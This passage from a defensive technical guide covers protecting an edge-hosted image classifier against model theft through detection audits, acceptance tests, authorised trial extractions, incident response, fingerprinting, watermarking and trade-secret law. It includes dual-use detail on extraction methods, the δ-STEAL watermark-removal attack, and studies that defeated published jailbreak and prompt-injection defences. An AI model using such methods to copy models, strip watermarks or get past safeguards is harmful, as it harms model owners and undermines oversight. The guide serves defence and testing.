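| Time before it can act | Milliseconds | A minute or more; up to a week for group analysis |
| Data sent each day | Alarms only | 80 MB of vectors, or 8 GB of photographs |
| Thief who uses one site | 38% of that site's traffic | 2% of all traffic |
| Thief who uses every site | 2% of each site's traffic | 2% of all traffic, with each account's full history |
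| Time to fill a block of 1,500 | About 13 hours | 27 minutes |
| If the link fails | Continues | Waits for the missing data |

A local thief is hard to detect from the centre because traffic from the other 29 sites dilutes the evidence, but a thief who reaches every site, by travelling or over the internet, is hard to detect at any one of them. If that thief has 50 accounts, each account sends about one picture a day to each site, so a site takes two weeks to fill a 16-picture window for each account.

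The two kinds of analysis therefore complement each other. Each site can run ADD on its callers and an MMD test on its own traffic, and send its vectors to the centre every few minutes. The centre merges each account's history and searches for groups once a week. The vectors need little bandwidth, since 80 megabytes a day averages about 7 kilobits a second across all the sites. If a link fails, the site stores less than 3 megabytes a day until the link is restored. Sites that already share their query budgets can send the vectors over the same connection.

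### Why most alarms are wrong

Suppose a service has 100,000 callers, of whom 10 are thieves. Its detector flags 95% of thieves and only 1% of honest callers, which would be a very good result. The share of alarms that are right is

(10 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.95 + 99,990 × 0.01) = 9.5 / 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%.

The audit flags about 1,000 honest callers along with nine or ten thieves. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 250 hours, more than six weeks of one person's work. Banning everyone flagged would remove over 100 honest customers for each thief.

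The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate:

| Honest callers flagged | False alarms | Thieves flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 9.5 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

The first row corresponds to the threshold in the ADD tests. Even detecting every thief would raise the 0.9% in the second row only to 1%.

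Published tests are too small to show that a detector achieves the false-alarm rate in the table's last row. Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 honest clients. Even if none of them set off an alarm, the true rate could still be about 10%. A developer would need about 30,000 honest clients without an alarm to be reasonably sure of a 0.01% rate. Khilar makes the same point about time. Because samples from one week resemble each other, finding no false alarms in 960 samples from the same 24 weeks rules out only rates above about 12%.

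A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If a check of payment records also cleared 99% of the honest callers and kept 95% of the thieves flagged, about nine thieves and ten honest callers would remain. Running the same detector again a week later helps much less, because honest callers who send unusual images, such as a garage that repairs vintage tractors, will still be sending them.

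An alarm should therefore trigger a review or a tighter limit, and the developer should ban the account only after a person finds other evidence. The reviewer can check whether the business exists, its volume is plausible, its phones or payment details match other flagged accounts, and the customer has a good explanation, such as testing the app before buying it for 40 garages. During the review, the developer can cut the account's allowance from 1,000 photographs a day to 100. A mechanic who sends 40 a day won't notice, but a thief will need 500 days instead of 50 to collect 50,000 answers on that account.

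## Testing the defences and responding to a suspected theft

Even well-designed controls can leave a server exposed if someone later opens a port to unauthorised users. An acceptance test checks the running system before customers connect, and again after each change to the software, the network or the model. The car-parts company would run it at all 30 of its sites. The operator has to agree to the test in writing first, or its security team may treat the tester as an intruder.

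### Three places to call from

The tester starts without a credential and tries to get an answer from three places:

| Where the tester calls from | What the tester tries | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The public internet | Every port on the site's addresses, and its domain names | Only the gateway replies, and it refuses |
| A phone at the site with an ordinary prepaid SIM | The same, plus any private addresses the phone can reach | Only the gateway replies, and it refuses |
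| A test application on the same host | The gateway, then the inference server's own port | The gateway refuses, and the server drops the connection |

Before testing whether an edge site rejects unauthorised requests, the tester should send a photograph with a valid credential and confirm that a label comes back, because a crashed site would fail those requests too. The tester should also check that the valid request appears in the edge site's own gateway log, because the operator may be routing the phone's traffic through a central site instead of the local exit, in which case the test is examining the wrong path.

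### Every caller against every model

Next, the tester tries every type of caller against every model and operation. For the car-parts company, there might be eight types of caller: a mechanic, the insurer's application, the test team, the release system, a caller with no credential, one with an expired token, one with a suspended account, and one using a token copied from another phone. With three models (the current one, an older version and the unreleased lorry model) and five operations (query, list, load, copy and delete), that makes

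8 × 3 × 5 = 120 requests.

If the test team is allowed to query and list all three models, only 20 of the test requests should succeed. A script that sends one request a second can cover all 30 sites in an hour. The tester should use dummy models with the same permissions as the real ones to test loading, copying and deleting, because a gateway that fails the deletion test will delete the model.

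The limits need testing too. The tester uses up an account's allowance at one site, then sends one more photograph to another site, which should refuse it. The tester also sends 100 photographs in one request and checks that the count rises by 100. Finally, the tester withdraws a token while a script is using it and counts the answers that still arrive. If sites receive a list of withdrawn tokens every ten seconds, a server that gives 50 answers a second should give no more than about 500 after the withdrawal.

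### A trial theft

These checks show whether the controls work as designed, but the design may still let a customer copy the model. The company can test this by authorising someone to try to copy it. The trial needs a written scope, a secure place for the collected answers and a date for destroying the copies.

The query budget should match what the limits allow a plausible thief:

*B* = accounts × monthly budget × months

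An account limited to 5,000 photographs a month can collect 15,000 answers in three months. A second trial uses 50,000 answers to show what happens without the limits. A thief with ten accounts could also collect that many in a month if nobody noticed.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend specifying the attacker's pictures, any pretrained network, the form of the API's answers and the substitute's architecture before the test starts. They also advise counting any answers used to tune the substitute towards the query budget. For the car-parts company, the realistic attacker is a competitor that has its own catalogue and a public pretrained network, and receives only labels from the API. The tester must remove any photographs that also appear in the company's training or test data, or the copy will look better than a competitor's would.

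Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) provide a useful template in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels, using three sources of pictures, three substitute architectures, four ways of choosing queries and five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000. That made 180 substitutes for each target. The car-parts company doesn't need so many, but testing several budgets would show where further queries stop helping the attacker.

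Two of their findings affect how to run a trial. Attackers tended to overestimate their success when their pictures were simpler than the original training data, and to underestimate it when their pictures were more complex. The company should therefore measure fidelity on photographs like those its customers send, rather than on the attacker's collection. More accurate targets also allowed higher-fidelity copies, because substitutes reproduced the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. The company should therefore run a new trial whenever it improves the model, even if the limits haven't changed.

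The tester should collect the 15,000 answers through the real gateway over the full three months, without telling the people who review alarms. This shows whether the audit detects the collection and, if so, how many answers the tester has by then. For a quicker result, the tester can raise one account's limit and collect the answers in a day, but that doesn't test the audit.

For an intrusion-detection model, the tester should also measure transferability, meaning what share of the altered pictures that fool the substitute also fool the original. Oliynyk and colleagues found no common way of measuring it, so the trial report has to include how the tester altered the pictures.

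### What a rival could have learned anyway

Suppose the trial produces these results, which are invented:

| Substitute | Answers from the API | Fidelity | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained without access to the model | 0 | 78% | None |
| Trained under the limits | 15,000 | 84% | 6 points |
| Trained without the limits | 50,000 | 93% | 15 points |

A rival's model built without any contact with the server would already agree with the server's model on about 78% of photographs, because two accurate models usually both give the correct label. If each is right on 88% of photographs and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 77%, and the occasional shared mistake brings their agreement to about 78%. Only the remaining 6 points of the 84% agreement can have come from the API. Without the limits, the tester gained 15 points over the baseline,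 so the limits prevented 9 of them.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) showed how much an attacker's own data can contribute to a copied model's accuracy. An attacker who queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with half of its original training pictures got a copy with 92.09% accuracy, against 95.54% for the original. Copies trained on the pictures' true labels instead of the model's answers performed almost equally well, so an attacker who already had those pictures and labels would have gained almost nothing from the model. The experiments measured accuracy rather than fidelity, but the same comparison works for both.

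The baseline should use the same images, architecture and pretrained network as the other substitutes, but with labels that a rival could get without querying the API, perhaps 5,000 that a technician assigns by hand. A weak baseline would exaggerate the leakage.

A small gain over the baseline can still be worth money, because the API labels the thief's data. If the baseline would need another 10,000 hand-labelled photographs to reach 84%, at 30 seconds each, the thief has saved about 83 hours of work. Shafran and colleagues note that labels for ordinary pictures are often cheap, but medical labels are likely to cost much more. Labelling data from an oilfield or a factory may also need an expert.

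The margin of error on the 6-point gain is about 2.4 points either way with 2,000 test photographs, but nearly 8 with 200, in which case the gain could be chance. Results also vary between training runs, so the tester should train each substitute several times. Before seeing the results, the company should decide the largest gain it will accept.

### What the defences cost

The same test should record what honest customers pay for this protection. Here are some more invented results:

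| Cost | How to measure it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Typical answer; slowest 1% of answers | 20 ms; 35 ms | 21 ms; 65 ms |
| False alarms | Honest accounts flagged in a month, and hours spent on review | None | 20 of 2,000; 5 hours |
| Lost accuracy | The same labelled photographs, with the controls off and on | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The slowest answers matter because an average can hide a delay that affects only a few requests. For example, fetching a lease of queries adds 30 milliseconds to a mechanic's first photograph of the day, but less than one millisecond to the average over 40 photographs. Accuracy stays the same here because the API returns the model's top label unchanged. If the company adds noise, it should measure accuracy separately for rare parts, because a small overall loss may fall mostly on them.

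Zhao and colleagues consider protection and performance particularly difficult to balance in high-stakes applications. The operator of an intrusion-detection system should therefore also record how many intruders the model misses with the controls on.

### Why published results are not enough

A good result in a published test does not replace the trial, because such tests are often weak. Zhou and colleagues, whose literature search ran to June 2026, examined 50 defences for language-model services and found that researchers had tested only 15 (30%) on a production service. Among attack and measurement studies, 45 of 70 (64%) included tests on a production service.

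They also checked whether defences had been tested against adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works and change their methods to get around it. Of 20 defences meant to keep a model within its rules, 5 had a full adaptive test, 7 a partial one and 8 none. These defences deal with jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which users or hidden text cause a model to ignore its instructions, so the count doesn't show how well researchers test defences against theft.

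Testing matters because published results can overstate how well a defence works. Zhou and colleagues describe a study that defeated all 12 of the jailbreak and prompt injection defences it tried. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model theft itself, found that many defences can be fooled or work only under specific conditions.

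The company should therefore tell its tester exactly how the limits, the answer format and the detectors work. For example, a tester who knows that the audit compares pictures with the training data will send ordinary photographs of car parts.

### Responding to a suspected theft

Suppose an alarm leads a reviewer to an account that has collected 14,000 answers in three months and lists an empty shop as its business address.

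The company should preserve the logs first, because its retention rules will keep deleting evidence. If it keeps feature vectors for 90 days, it deletes the oldest day's vectors every night. It should stop deletion for the suspected account, copy the records to storage that the gateway's administrators can't alter, and record a hash of each file so that it can later prove nobody changed it. The operator and any cloud partner need to preserve their records too. In the EU, the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data it needs for a legal claim, but that doesn't justify keeping every other customer's photographs.

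Next, the company restricts the caller. A temporary limit of 100 photographs a day is less likely to alert the thief than a ban. If somebody is downloading the weights or running commands on the server, the company should disconnect them immediately, because they may have the whole model within an hour.

Once the evidence is good enough, the company revokes the account's credentials at all sites, including refresh tokens, device keys, certificates and any old API keys. It should then try the revoked credentials at each of the 30 sites, including any that were offline when it sent the revocation. If the thief stole an honest garage's credentials, the garage needs new ones and an explanation.

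The company then applies the audit's checks to the full year of basic records to find linked accounts. It should also review accounts that become busy just after the revocation.

Last, the company assesses how much the thief took by counting the different photographs and checking which categories they covered, which model versions answered and whether the answers included scores. In the trial, 15,000 labels gave the tester a copy with 84% fidelity, so a thief whose account collected 14,000 may have a copy about that good. If the company still has the thief's photographs, it can train a substitute on the same photographs and answers and measure its fidelity directly.

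A thief would keep the stolen copy even if the operator replaced the model. But if the model is used for site security, the operator should warn the site's security staff and test a retrained version against altered pictures that fool the old one. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, suggests that US courts may increasingly expect companies to log interactions and document how they respond when a model discloses something it shouldn't. The reviewer should therefore record each decision and when it was made.

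### Showing that a rival's model is a copy

Some months later, a competitor might launch a suspiciously similar app. The owner can check it for a watermark, which is a secret pattern built into a model or its answers, or a fingerprint, which identifies a model by its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues use "fingerprint" to mean a secret input-output pair built into the weights, but owners can also look for odd behaviour that the model already has.

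For the car-parts model, the company could collect 100 secret photographs that the original mislabels in distinctive ways, send them to the suspect app and count the matching mistakes. Suppose models trained without access to the original repeat 5% of those mistakes, and the suspect repeats 25 of the 100. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least 25 matches by chance is less than one in ten billion.

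The trial extraction helps the company choose these photographs. The best are those on which the trial copies repeated the original's mistake and the baseline models didn't. Several baselines are necessary because independently trained models that learned from similar data may share mistakes, which would make chance matches more common than assumed in the calculation. The company should test its final choice on new copies and baselines, and deposit a dated hash of the photographs with a third party before any dispute. It should also keep some photographs in reserve, since a suspect could correct the answer to any it has been sent.

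A hidden watermark is more reliable evidence against somebody who took the weights file, which contains it, than against somebody who copied the model by querying it, because the copy usually lacks the watermark. *MEA-Defender* (2024) explains that the thief's query images typically differ from the special ones the owner used to embed the watermark, so the thief never collects the answers that would transfer it to the copy.

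A vision language model that writes descriptions can carry a watermark in its ordinary answers. In one scheme that Zhou and colleagues describe, the previous word fragment determines a "green list" containing a share *γ* of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours fragments on that list. A detector counts the green fragments *G* in a text of *T* fragments and calculates

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

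If half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 fragments contains 130 green ones, *z* = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unwatermarked texts would score that high. A model trained on enough watermarked answers may also learn to favour green fragments, so the owner can run this test on text from a suspect model.

Thieves can remove such traces. *δ-STEAL* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds noise to the numbers representing each word fragment while the copy is training. The copy still learns the task, but the noise obscures the watermark. At best, the attack evaded detection with a success rate of 96.95% without making the copy much less useful, though adding more noise makes the copy worse. An owner therefore can't treat a negative watermark test as proof of innocence.

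A watermark match can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which attackers queried a watermarked service and learned to imitate its watermark in other text. A match is much more convincing alongside logs of who collected the answers.

### Why weak access control can weaken a legal claim

The owner of a stolen model will probably consider a trade-secret claim, because the alternatives are limited. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether copying a model through its answers is theft if nobody owns copyright in those answers. Copyright is unlikely to cover a label as short as "brake caliper". Patents can protect some technical improvements, but the law firm Steptoe cites *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, in which a US appeals court held in 2025 that merely applying ordinary machine learning to a new field isn't patentable.

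In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3)). The information must also have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily learn it by proper means. In the European Union, Article 2 of Directive (EU) 2016/943 similarly requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Neither law requires perfect security, but an owner who left an inference server open to anyone with a SIM card would have trouble meeting either standard.

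Weak access control can also make the copying look lawful. The US act's definition of improper means includes misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but excludes reverse engineering. Article 3 of the EU directive allows people to observe, study and test a product available to the public. A competitor that queried an open server can argue that it did exactly this, but the argument is harder to make if it invented 50 garages to get past a gateway.

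Several American lawsuits raised these questions without settling them. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI assistant for medical professionals, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used stolen credentials and manipulative questions to obtain the assistant's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide it. According to JD Supra, Pathway replied that questioning a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Chambers reports that OpenEvidence cited its terms of use, encryption, employee confidentiality agreements and training of the model to resist such questions as evidence that it had taken reasonable measures to protect the prompt.

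The court never decided who was right in the Pathway case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October, after Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. Troutman (2025), discussing the case against Doximity, asks whether details that a model gives out freely can still be a trade secret. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim in that case too, but its contract claim survived a motion to dismiss, according to Steptoe.

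A third lawsuit, against Veracity-Health, is closer to the car-parts case. OpenEvidence alleged that the defendants asked its model more than 600 carefully chosen questions to train an imitation. It sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but not for theft of trade secrets. Steptoe suggests this may be because anyone can observe a model's answers. The weights file is easier to defend as a secret, since customers never see it. All three cases concern an online service for doctors, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a mobile edge server.

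A developer shouldn't rely on trade-secret law alone. Steptoe recommends requiring callers to accept terms of use before they receive a key, and having those terms explicitly forbid model extraction, automated collection and high-volume harvesting of answers. This protection also depends on access control, because someone who gets in through an open port hasn't agreed to the terms.

Dated acceptance test results from all 30 sites, with a record of each repair, could serve as evidence that the company took reasonable measures. But if the results list an open port in March that nobody closed until September, the competitor could use them to argue that the company did not.
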